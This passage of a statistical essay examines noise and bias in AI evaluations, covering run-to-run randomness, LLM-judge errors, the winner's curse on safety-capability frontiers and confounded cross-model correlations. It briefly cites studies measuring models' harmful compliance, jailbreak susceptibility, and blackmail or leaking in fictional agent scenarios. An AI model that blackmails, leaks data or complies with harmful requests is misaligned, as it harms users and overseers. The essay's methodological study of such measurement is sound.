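Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. The *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found that accuracy varied by up to 15% on AIME'24. This mathematics competition has only 30 questions, so each correct answer is worth 3.3 percentage points.

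Safety tests have the same problem. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, 20 times each at various temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different labels (refusal, partial answer or full answer) on different runs. At temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next word, 5% to 12% still did, partly because of tiny differences in the computation and partly because the judge labeled responses inconsistently.

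This instability affects the overall score less than these figures suggest. Even if a quarter of the 876 prompts were coin flips and the rest never changed, the harmful score would have a standard deviation of only about 0.8 points across runs. The instability matters more to anyone who needs to know whether a model will *ever* comply with a particular request, since a user can ask again.

Researchers can reduce this kind of noise by averaging the scores of several answers to each question. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More answers could cut it by at most two thirds in that example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. The gain can be larger for paired comparisons, where much of the question noise has already canceled. On HumanEval,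 a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

Miller also suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. That is roughly how many are needed to detect a 3-point difference if the answers contain no randomness. With one randomly sampled answer per question, the same example needs more than 3,500. Miller points out that lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce this randomness, because it changes the behavior being measured and can increase the variation between questions.

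### Randomness in training

Training a model twice with the same recipe does not produce identical models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three training runs that differed only in the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. The models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points, which was larger than the effect of any data or recipe change the researchers tested. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The lowest-scoring model also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% for the other two, so it may have lost points more for format than for ability.

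Whether this variation counts as error depends on the claim. A developer choosing between two finished models can ignore it, because people will use those specific models. But a researcher who claims that a recipe lowers capability by 2 points must account for it. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs, detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power would take about 76 runs of each recipe, even on a test with unlimited questions. With a standard deviation of 1 point, it would take four runs of each.

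Large effects are easier to establish. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning several models (training them further on new data) five times each with different seeds. The harmfulness scores varied, sometimes substantially, but fine-tuning made the models considerably more harmful every time.

### Prompt wording

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the instructions. That 1.4-point range is small, but not much smaller than the 2-point loss in the example above. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses ran on until they were cut short. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share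 of the score's variance due to prompt wording from 2.7% to 70%. The effect of prompt wording therefore depends mostly on whether the model still produces answers that the scoring program can read.

For agents, the equivalent of the prompt is the scaffold, or harness, which is the software that supplies the model's instructions and tools. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, point out that agent tests score a model and its scaffold together. Messing reanalyzed 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The published intervals, which counted only the variation between reruns, separated four of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. When he also allowed for the choice of tasks and for some models suiting some scaffolds better than others (a standard deviation of 3.5 points), none of the pairs were clearly different.

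### Rare failures

The standard error formula works badly when failures are rare, as they often are on safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answers, the formula produces a standard error of zero, as though the test had proved the model perfectly safe.

A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is 5% when $p \approx 3/n$. A model with no failures in 100 trials could therefore still have a true rate of 3%, and one with no failures in 1,000 could have a rate of 0.3%. In Al Hasan and Biswas's data, Falcon-3-7B stayed on the frontier only because its harmful score was zero. Even a score of zero on a thousand prompts would not have shown that it was safer than Qwen, which scored 0.16%.

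Differences between low failure rates are also hard to detect. A researcher needs about 2,300 prompts per model to tell a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate with the same power as before, and about 23,500 to tell 0.2% from 0.1%.

The main disagreement over Miller's method is about small tests. The method assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, an approximation that the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argued in reply, in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, that tests with fewer than a few hundred questions are too small for this. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a simple Bayesian interval. Both are available in standard software and keep a sensible width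 when a model gets every question right or every question wrong.

The normal interval's shortfall is only 2.5 points when averaged over true scores spread evenly from 0% to 100%, but it is much larger near the ends. With 100 prompts and a true harmful rate of 2%, the interval contains the true rate about 87% of the time. With a true rate of 0.5%, it does so only about 39% of the time, because most such tests find no failures and give an interval of zero width. Miller's formula is fine for a capability test with a thousand questions and scores around 80%, but Bowyer and colleagues are clearly right about harmful scores near zero.

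### Mistakes by the judge

All the errors so far are random, and researchers can reduce them by collecting more data of the right kind. Grading 100,000 answers instead of 100 does not reduce judge error, because a judge that is too strict will still be too strict.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard formula from medical testing. Suppose a judge catches a share $c$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones. If the true harmful rate is $h$, the judge reports on average

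$$h_{\text{reported}} = c\,h + f\,(1 - h).$$

A fairly good judge might catch 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 3% of safe ones. If 2% of answers are harmful, it would flag $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.03 \times 98\% \approx 4.7\%$ of all answers, more than double the true rate, and most of the flagged answers would be safe.

| True harmful rate | Reported harmful rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 3.9% |
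| 2% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 11.7% |
| 50% | 46.5% |

The judge also compresses differences between models. The formula is a straight line with slope $c - f$, here 0.87, so each true point of difference shows up as 0.87 points. If a developer halves the true harmful rate from 2% to 1%, the measured rate falls only from 4.7% to 3.9%, and detecting the change takes about 8,500 prompts per version instead of the 2,300 needed with a perfect judge. On a frontier plot, compressing the safety axis makes the tradeoff look steeper. If capability is scored with an answer key and safety with this judge, the apparent loss of capability per point of safety is about 15% too high. With a judge that catches 70% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, it is 67% too high.

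If researchers know $c$ and $f$, they can reverse the formula to recover the true rate. But they have to estimate both from human-labeled answers, and rare harms require many labels. With 200 hand-labeled safe answers, uncertainty about the 3% false-alarm rate alone gives the estimate of a 2% true rate a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Reducing that to 0.2 points takes more than 9,000 labels.

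The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by having two judges grade answers from Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On the biology questions, both judges graded Qwen 2.5 far more accurately than Gemma 3. Applying one shared correction to both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. Researchers can avoid this by labeling a separate sample of answers from each model, but that gives up much of the saving from using an automated judge.

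Safety training is likely to change a judge's accuracy, because it often changes a model's style as well as its behavior. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changes in features such as an answer's style could raise the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. With a 24-point increase, the judge in the example would catch 66% of harmful answers instead of 90%. For a model with a true harmful rate of 10%, the measured rate would then fall from 11.7% to 9.3% even though the model was no safer.

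Judges' accuracy also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges did little better than chance on answers to adversarial prompts. But the researchers checked only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result applies to difficult cases, not to judging in general.

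The choice of judge can affect a score more than everything else. Messing had three judges rate 141 responses from four models on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the final score, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5% on its own. In his safety example and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the real uncertainty was two to three times as large. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error on AILuminate. Using the same judge for every model in a plot makes overall strictness matter less when comparing them, but it does not remove the unequal treatment that Fiedler found.

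### Which parts of the finance comparison hold

Investors and AI researchers both select on noisy estimates, so luck affects what they pick. Broadie's investor needed less data to rank two securities when their returns were more closely correlated, and pairing reduces the number of questions a researcher needs for the same reason.

Noise is usually smaller relative to the differences being measured in AI evaluations than in investment returns, at least when the models are very different. In Broadie's example, the standard error of one security's average return was larger than the range of true averages. On a test with 1,000 independent questions, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, and a strong model may beat a weak one by tens of points. AI evaluation most resembles finance when the configurations are close together, like versions of one model trained with slightly different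 amounts of safety data. Investors can estimate risk fairly well and struggle mainly with average returns. AI researchers face the harder problem on both axes, because safety and capability scores are both averages.

Researchers can rerun an AI evaluation in hours, whereas nobody can rerun the stock market of the 1990s. But rerunning an evaluation reduces only the error from randomness in the model's answers. Researchers need new questions to reduce the error from the choice of questions, and new training runs to learn about a training recipe. They can also lose access to a model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* notes that companies often change or withdraw closed models without notice, and that they frequently suspended the study's accounts for sending harmful requests.

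Investors don't need a judge to measure returns. If a security returned 3% last month, that figure is exact, and the uncertainty is about what it implies for the future. AI researchers can reduce random errors far more easily than investors can, but their evaluation scores also contain systematic errors with no real equivalent in market returns.

**Mixing.** Investors can split their money between securities however they like. A developer can't hold half a model, but there are three rough substitutes. One is to send each request to one of two models at random, which simply averages their scores. Another is to use a router, a program that sends risky-looking requests to the safer model and the rest to the more capable one. Take the true scores of configurations A and C from the invented example at the start, and suppose the safety test contains only harmful requests and the capability test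 only harmless ones:

| Configuration | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 95 | 60 |
| C alone | 80 | 75 |
| A or C at random, half the requests each | 87.5 | 67.5 |
| Router that makes no mistakes | 95 | 75 |
| Router that misdirects 10% of requests | 93.5 | 73.5 |
| B alone | 90 | 70 |

The random mixture is worse than B on both axes, but even the imperfect router is better than B on both, so a frontier of single models can understate what a developer could achieve. Real routers may do worse than this on requests that are hard to classify, and a developer would have to test the combined system as a new configuration. The third substitute is merging, in which a developer averages the parameters of two compatible models. The merged model may be better or worse than either original, and the developer would have to test it too, because its scores can't be calculated from theirs.

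Because mixing is so limited, the most extreme failures in finance, such as a portfolio weight of −535%, don't carry over to models. The formulas of Shepard and of Bodnar and colleagues don't apply either, since they describe what happens when an investor fits portfolio weights to estimated covariances. The closest parallel is the high-return end of Broadie's frontier, because a developer who picks one configuration also bears its full estimation error. Broadie's finding that a longer list of candidates increases the overstatement should therefore apply to developers too.

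**Going out of date.** Old returns become misleading because companies and markets change. A downloaded model stays the same, but its old scores can become less useful because developers may train newer models on published questions and test makers add or replace questions. On LiveCodeBench, a growing set of programming problems, Truong and Koyejo found that newer models had results for all 1,055 problems, while older ones had them for only the first 713 or 880. If the later problems are harder, the newer models' averages look too low beside the older models'. A researcher can compare every model on the 713 problems they share, but those are the problems newer models are most likely to have seen in training.

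## Why choosing the best scores distorts a frontier

### The winner's curse

Suppose a developer measures $k$ configurations on one test and picks the one with the highest score. Even if the scores are right on average for every configuration, the winning score is usually too high. Write $v_i$ for the true score of configuration $i$ and $\hat{v}_i$ for its measured score. Let $w$ be the configuration that scored highest and $b$ the one that is truly best. Then

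$$\hat{v}_w - v_w \;\ge\; \hat{v}_w - v_b \;\ge\; \hat{v}_b - v_b.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because no configuration has a higher true score than $b$, and the right-hand one holds because none has a higher measured score than $w$. Luck does not affect which configuration is $b$, so the error in its score averages zero. The winner's error therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever luck could have changed the winner. The middle term also shows that the highest measured score is, on average, higher than the best true score.

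This is the winner's curse, named for auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the prize most. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that it applies to decisions in general. People who take unbiased estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect to be disappointed. The proof above follows Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Smith and Winkler thought that researchers in their field did not appreciate the problem, and their warning seems to have had little effect even in *Management Science*, the journal that published it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal's past decade, and all but two relied on an evaluation method prone to the winner's curse.

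The overstatement is easiest to calculate when all the configurations are equally good. If each has the true score $v$ and the errors are roughly normal,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \hat{v}_i\right] = v + m_k\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\,\sqrt{1-r}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the result on a single question, and $r$ is the correlation between the errors of any two configurations. The factor $m_k$ is the average value of the largest of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. The overstatement therefore grows with the number of candidates, as it did when Broadie's investors considered more securities, but each additional candidate adds less to it. A developer needs four times as many questions to halve the overstatement.

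Configurations that answer the same questions share some of their errors, so $r$ is usually positive. An $r$ of 0.5, which is typical in Wang's comparisons of language models, makes the overstatement 29% smaller than it would be with independent errors.

Equal true scores are the worst case. Smith and Winkler also simulated three alternatives with evenly spaced true values, but an error in the simulation made the curse look too mild. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures:

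| Gap between neighbors, in standard errors | Average overstatement of the winner, in standard errors | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With 200 questions and scores around 70%, a gap of three standard errors is almost 10 points. With 5,000 questions it is about 2.

### Twenty identical configurations

On a frontier, the winner's curse affects both axes at once. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model, and the differences between them turn out not to matter at all. Every version has a true safety of 90% and a true capability of 70%, so the true frontier is a single point. The developer tests each version on 200 safety questions and 200 capability questions. The standard errors are

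$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 3.2 \text{ points}.$$

For twenty candidates, $m_k$ is 1.87. If the errors are independent, the best measured safety score will average about 94%, and the best measured capability score about 76%.

The same version gets both the highest safety score and the highest capability score only about one time in twenty. Choosing the version with the highest safety score doesn't favor high or low capability scores, so its measured capability averages 70%. Likewise, the version with the highest capability score has an average measured safety of 90%. The estimated frontier therefore runs, on average, from 94% safety and 70% capability to 90% safety and 76% capability. A reader of the plot would infer a loss of 1.5 points of capability for each point of safety gained, which is just the ratio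 of the capability score's standard error to the safety score's.

Other versions will usually lie between these two. To count them, rank all twenty by measured safety, with the safest first. The version in place $j$ is non-dominated only if its capability score beats those of the $j-1$ versions above it. Its capability score has nothing to do with its place in the ranking, so the probability of this is $1/j$. The expected number of versions that look non-dominated is then

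$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{20} \approx 3.6.$$

Ties make the actual number slightly lower. The errors don't have to be normal, because *Smoothed Analysis of the Expected Number of Maximal Points in Two Dimensions* (Díaz and Golin, 2018) gives the same sum for any two independent distributions. For the versions that look non-dominated, measured safety is too high by about 1.8 points on average, and measured capability by about 2.8.

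Testing more versions makes the picture look better and fuller, though nothing about the models has changed:

| Versions tested | Best measured safety | Best measured capability | Versions that look non-dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 72% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 92% | 74% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 93% | 75% | 2.9 |
| 20 | 94% | 76% | 3.6 |
| 100 | 95% | 78% | 5.2 |

A longer test lowers the estimated frontier toward the true scores but does not change its shape. With 800 questions per axis, the best scores among the twenty versions average 92% and 73%. But on average 3.6 versions still look non-dominated, and the apparent tradeoff is still 1.5 points of capability per point of safety. Giving every version the same questions has a similar effect. If the correlation between versions' scores is 0.5 on each test, the best scores average about 93% and 74%, and the number of non-dominated versions and the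 apparent tradeoff stay the same.

Extra axes make the problem worse. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) notes that each added dimension makes dominance harder to achieve, so fewer points are dominated. For twenty identical versions, adding a third independent measure, such as running cost, raises the expected number of non-dominated versions from 3.6 to 7.3. A fourth raises it to 11, so more than half of the versions would look efficient.

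### Why the slope is no evidence

The frontier's downward slope in this example is not by itself evidence of a tradeoff, because every set of non-dominated configurations slopes downward by the definition of dominance. This is true whether safety and capability conflict, are unrelated or rise together across the models as a group. If a teacher plots a class's history marks against their mathematics marks, the points for the non-dominated students will also slope downward, even if students who are good at one subject are usually good at the other.

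The number of configurations on the frontier is more informative. With twenty configurations and unrelated scores, the count averages 3.6 with a standard deviation of 1.4. If all twenty were on the frontier, chance would be a very poor explanation. A count of three or four is typical of unrelated scores, although it doesn't rule out a weak tradeoff.

A model on the frontier may also drop off it when measured again. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that models on the frontier for one set of data may be dominated on another. *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) uses a simulation to show why. The researchers ran a noisy search with two objectives, then measured selected solutions 100 times each. Each solution's repeated scores formed an elliptical cloud, and the original frontier consisted of the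 luckiest points in these clouds.

### Inflation on real leaderboards

Real models differ in ability and share many of their errors, so the inflation is usually smaller than in the example. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the inflation in the top score on 14 AI benchmarks by redrawing the tasks many times and ranking the models again each time. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven exceeded 1 point. The two largest came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

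SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries and 500 tasks. The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, of which an estimated 0.9 points was inflation from choosing the best score. The inflation would have been almost 5 points if all 173 entries had been equally good and their errors independent. Even 0.9 points is more than the leaderboard's typical advance, since the top score rose 13 times in 2025 by a median of 0.8 points.

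Xu and colleagues also tested directly for the winner's curse. They randomly split each benchmark's tasks into two halves, picked the leader on one half and scored it on the other. Over 200 splits per benchmark, the leaders scored about 2.4 points higher on the half used to select them. Half-length tests exaggerate the effect by a factor of about 1.4, so it should be smaller on the full benchmarks.

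The number of candidates includes unpublished ones. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite Meta, which tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform where chatbots compete, then released the best one. Variants of one model make many of the same mistakes, so 27 of them offer fewer chances for a lucky score than 27 unrelated models would. Yang and Chen calculate that they count as 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how similar they are. A developer who keeps revising a model against the same test also adds a candidate with each revision.

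### A frontier of quality and cost

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, studied the winner's curse on an AI frontier whose axes are quality and cost, not safety. They ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, ten times per question. Their frontier shows what an ideal router could achieve by sending each question to the best model for it. The usual way to estimate this is to average each model's runs on a question, take the highest average, and repeat for every question. With $L$ models and $G$ runs, this overstates the router's true quality by approximately

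$$\bar{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log L}{G}},$$

where $\bar{\sigma}$ is the typical standard deviation of a single run and the logarithm is natural. The derivation assumes that the runs are independent, that their errors are normal, and that all the models are equally good and equally variable on a given question.

The formula has the same form as the one for a single test, with $\sqrt{2\log L}$ in place of $m_k$. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) proves that this square root is an upper bound on the expected maximum. For 21 models, the bound is 2.47 and the exact value is 1.89, so the formula overestimates the bias by about 30% even when its assumptions hold.

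Taking the best of the noisy results inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%. This is apparently a relative figure, because the largest gap was only 4.5 percentage points, on the programming test BigCodeBench, where the estimate was 53.6% before correction and 49.1% after. Across all 16 benchmarks, the averages were 89.4% before and 88.8% after. The inflation was probably small because most models either nearly always or nearly never answer a given question correctly, so luck has little effect on their scores. Costs were further off. In the paper's table, the uncorrected costs are never higher than the corrected ones and often much lower, although the paper describes them as too high. The winner's curse should make uncorrected costs too low, since the selection favors models that happened to be cheap.

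Fowler and colleagues tried two corrections:

- **Extrapolation.** They calculated how the estimate falls as the number of runs increases, fitted a curve and read off its value for an unlimited number of runs. This assumes that the bias shrinks as $G^{-\lambda}$, with $\lambda$ between 0.25 and 0.75. In simulations the assumption held only from about 50 runs upward. They had ten, so they used a more flexible curve with five unknowns, and the result depends heavily on its shape.
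- **A statistical model of the answers.** Here every question has a difficulty and a topic, and every language model has an aptitude for each topic. A small neural network turns these into a probability of success, and the ideal router picks the highest probability. This assumes that the answers are otherwise independent, which may be wrong for models with similar training data. The researchers concede that some of the structure is ad hoc.

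They compared the two corrections with each other and tested them on artificial data with known answers. But the artificial data they describe came from the same statistical model, so a good result on that data is little evidence that the statistical model's structure fits real language models.

The 8.7% figure doesn't apply to safety frontiers. These usually compare models by their average scores, so much of the luck on individual questions cancels out before anyone chooses the best model. Fowler and colleagues' router chooses the best-scoring model on every question, which produces upward errors that averaging doesn't remove.

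### When too few methods have been tried

In the same study, plotting only single models would have caused a much larger error in the opposite direction. The best single model on each benchmark scored 82.4% on average, while the ideal router would have scored 88.8% even after correction. The plot would have missed that 6.4-point gain, whereas luck added only 0.6 points to the router's score. A real router would achieve only part of the gain.

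Economists face this problem when they estimate how much firms could produce from given inputs. One standard method, described in *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory* (2010), draws the lowest step-shaped curve that covers every firm in the data. If the data contain no errors, each point on the curve is something a firm achieved, so the curve can't lie beyond the true frontier. It falls short wherever the data lack the most efficient possible firm. Simar (2003), in *How to Improve the Performances of DEA/FDH Estimators*, notes that the curve can lie beyond the true frontier when the data are noisy, because noise may make some firms appear to have achieved the impossible.

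For AI models, the missing firms are training methods that nobody has tried. The true frontier of everything developers could build may lie well beyond that of the configurations they have tested. *SafeRI* (2026) gives an example, with several ways of making Qwen3.5-9B, a model that handles images and text, safer:

| Method | Safety | General capability |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.56 | 67.85 |
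| IMMUNE | 82.32 | 61.90 |
| DTR | 86.14 | 66.11 |
| SafeProbing | 88.07 | 57.23 |
| DPO (training on pairs of better and worse answers) | 88.85 | 44.95 |
| Always-on LoRA (a small trained add-on that is always active) | 89.41 | 60.44 |
| SafeRI (intervenes only when it detects a risk) | 88.88 | 67.64 |

Without SafeRI, the estimated frontier has just two points, the original model and the always-on add-on. The add-on gains 2.85 points of safety over the original model and loses 7.41 points of capability, or 2.6 points of capability per point of safety. SafeRI gains 2.32 points of safety and loses 0.21 points of capability, or less than 0.1 per point of safety. Adding one new method therefore removed most of the apparent tradeoff on this model.

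The researchers were testing their own method, and it did less well on three other models. It raised safety by only 0.71 to 1.16 points on these, and it lowered capability by 1.47 points on the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. But the older methods' frontier was clearly not the limit for the 9B model, unless luck accounts for most of a seven-point difference in capability.

A tradeoff can be real among the configurations tested without being a limit on what models can achieve. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that all its training configurations lay close to one downward line, with safety explaining 77% of the variance in helpfulness. Selection can't explain this pattern, because it covers every configuration and not just the non-dominated ones. Yet some of the models that had supplied the training data scored high on both measures, often by gathering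 information with the available tools and then offering the user clear options instead of acting directly. Training for safety and helpfulness together did not produce this strategy, only another point on the line.

### Which error is likely to prevail

The winner's curse is likely to be the larger error when there are many closely related configurations, each tested on few questions, as in a sweep of twenty settings of one training recipe with 200 questions per axis. In a comparison of three very different methods on 5,000 questions, by contrast, the standard errors would be at most 0.7 points, and the main doubt would be whether a fourth method could beat all three. That doubt is greatest when a problem is new and researchers have tried only the most obvious methods.

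A rough check is to divide the typical gap between neighboring configurations by the standard error. In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures for three alternatives, a ratio of one or less means the winner's score is too high by at least half a standard error. The overstatement is usually larger with more candidates. Once the ratio reaches three, luck adds little to the winner's score, and untried methods are the greater concern.

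Both errors can affect the same plot, and they don't usefully cancel. Luck might raise the estimated frontier to the height a better method would reach, but a developer who picked a configuration from it would still get that configuration's lower true scores.

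## When a correlation between safety and capability scores shows a tradeoff

The edge of a plot slopes downward whatever the data, so a researcher looking for a tradeoff can instead calculate the correlation between safety and capability scores across all the models. But this correlation may not predict what safety training would do to any one model, because existing models differ in much more than safety training, including size, age, training data and maker.

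A correlation between safety and capability scores across models can hide a tradeoff or suggest one that doesn't exist. Safety training might lower every model's capability score by five points, and the safest models might still be the most capable, because the companies that do the most safety training also build the strongest models. The safest models might also be the weakest even if safety training doesn't reduce capability, because weak models fail at harmful tasks along with everything else and therefore score as safer.

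### What researchers have found across models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, calculated how closely many safety tests track general capability. They used 24 base models (models without further training to follow instructions) and 22 chat models. Each model got a capability score, a weighted average of 14 ordinary benchmarks with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then correlated the models' ranks on this score with their ranks on each safety test. These are some of the results for chat models, where a positive number means that more capable models did better on safety:

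| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 0.83 |
| ETHICS (judging moral questions) | 0.80 |
| MACHIAVELLI (not seeking power in text games) | 0.46 |
| HarmBench (refusing to help with cybercrime) | −0.07 |
| Sycophancy (not telling users what they want to hear) | −0.73 |
| WMDP (not knowing dangerous biology) | −0.87 |

The researchers were worried about the opposite of a safety tax. If a safety test mostly measures capability, a developer can present ordinary progress as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. The table also shows that whether a tradeoff appears depends almost entirely on how "safety" is defined. The correlation for WMDP is strongly negative because knowledge lowers the safety score, and more capable models know more. The correlation can also depend on training. On the HarmBench cybercrime requests,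 it was −0.50 for base models, so more capable base models tended to be more harmful, but it almost disappeared for chat models.

The models in that study are several generations old, and most later correlations are weaker. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily agents turn to dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores explained only 9.7% of the variance in resistance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 in absolute value.

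Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that correlations between safety and capability scores changed when they included more models. Across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, capability had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. With 19 more models, the correlation was −0.16. For resistance to jailbreaks, it rose from +0.08 with 21 models to +0.34 with 41. The uncertainty is wide enough that either change could be noise.

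They also nearly reported a tradeoff that disappeared when more models were included. With seven models, the correlation was −0.64 between recognizing that a harmless record of an agent's actions is harmless (on a test called R-Judge) and not carrying out harmful tasks (on AgentHarm), which looked like the familiar tension between over-refusal and safety. With 18 models, it was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what would be expected if the two scores were unrelated. Even 18 models are too few to show whether the scores are related. The usual 95% interval around +0.02 runs from about −0.45 to +0.48, and leaving out a single developer's models moved the estimate to as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39.

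One or two unusual models can also strongly affect the correlation in a small sample. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models with jailbreak attempts and on cultural sensitivity, such as noticing that a proposed gift would offend in a particular country. The correlation between harmful compliance and cultural sensitivity, calculated from its published scores, is −0.74, but it is only −0.27 without the two worst models, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3.

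### How a third factor can hide a tradeoff

Biologists ran into this problem long before AI researchers did. An animal can't use the same energy for both breeding and survival, yet biologists often found that the animals that bred more also survived better. Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained in *Acquisition and Allocation of Resources* (1986) that some animals get more food than others, so they have more energy for both. Similarly, a family that spends more on its house has less left for a car, but families with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars as well.

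The same algebra works for developers. Suppose a developer has a total budget of effort $T$ and spends a share $b$ of it on safety, and that scores are proportional to effort:

$$S = bT, \qquad C = (1-b)\,T.$$

Each developer faces a strict tradeoff, since every unit of effort moved to safety is a unit lost to capability. Now compare developers whose budgets have mean $\mu_T$ and variance $\sigma_T^2$, and whose safety shares have mean $\bar{b}$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$. If budgets and shares are independent,

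$$\operatorname{Cov}(S, C) = \bar{b}(1-\bar{b})\,\sigma_T^2 - \sigma_b^2\,(\mu_T^2 + \sigma_T^2).$$

The correlation between safety and capability rises as budgets vary more and falls as priorities vary more. Suppose the average budget is 100 and the share spent on safety averages 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The correlation is −0.64 if budgets have a standard deviation of 5, zero if it is about 12.6, and +0.60 if it is 30. The amount of capability given up for each unit of safety is the same in all three cases.

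The model shows that a zero or positive correlation between safety and capability scores is poor evidence against a tradeoff when developers differ greatly in resources. Because the model assumes a tradeoff, it can't establish that one exists in AI.

Developers do seem to differ enough to affect the correlation between capability and safety scores. AISI concluded that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources a company puts into them. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the remaining variation in resisting jailbreaks. Among models from a single developer, the correlations between capability and safety varied in sign and averaged close to zero.

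*XL-SafetyBench* tested the ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, general knowledge had a correlation of −0.47 with harmful compliance, so the more capable combinations looked safer. After the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. Nearly all of the apparent benefit of capability came from differences between models or between languages, which can have many causes besides capability.

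### How the choice of models can create a tradeoff

Selection can produce a negative correlation where there was none. Suppose that safety and capability are unrelated across all the models developers train, but developers release only those with a high enough combined safety and capability score. A released model with poor safety must then have high capability, so the two are negatively correlated among released models. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

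To calculate the size of the effect, put both scores on a scale where their standard deviations are 1, and assume that they are normally distributed and uncorrelated. The sum $S + C$ and the difference $S - C$ are then independent, with equal variances. Selecting on the sum reduces the variance of the sum to some fraction $w$ of what it was but leaves the difference alone. The correlation among the selected models is therefore

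$$r = -\frac{1-w}{1+w}.$$

If there was already a correlation $\rho$ before selection, the same argument gives

$$r = \frac{(1+\rho)\,w - (1-\rho)}{(1+\rho)\,w + (1-\rho)}.$$

| Share of models released | Correlation, if 0 among all models | Correlation, if +0.3 among all models |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.17 | +0.14 |
| 50% | −0.47 | −0.19 |
| 25% | −0.61 | −0.38 |
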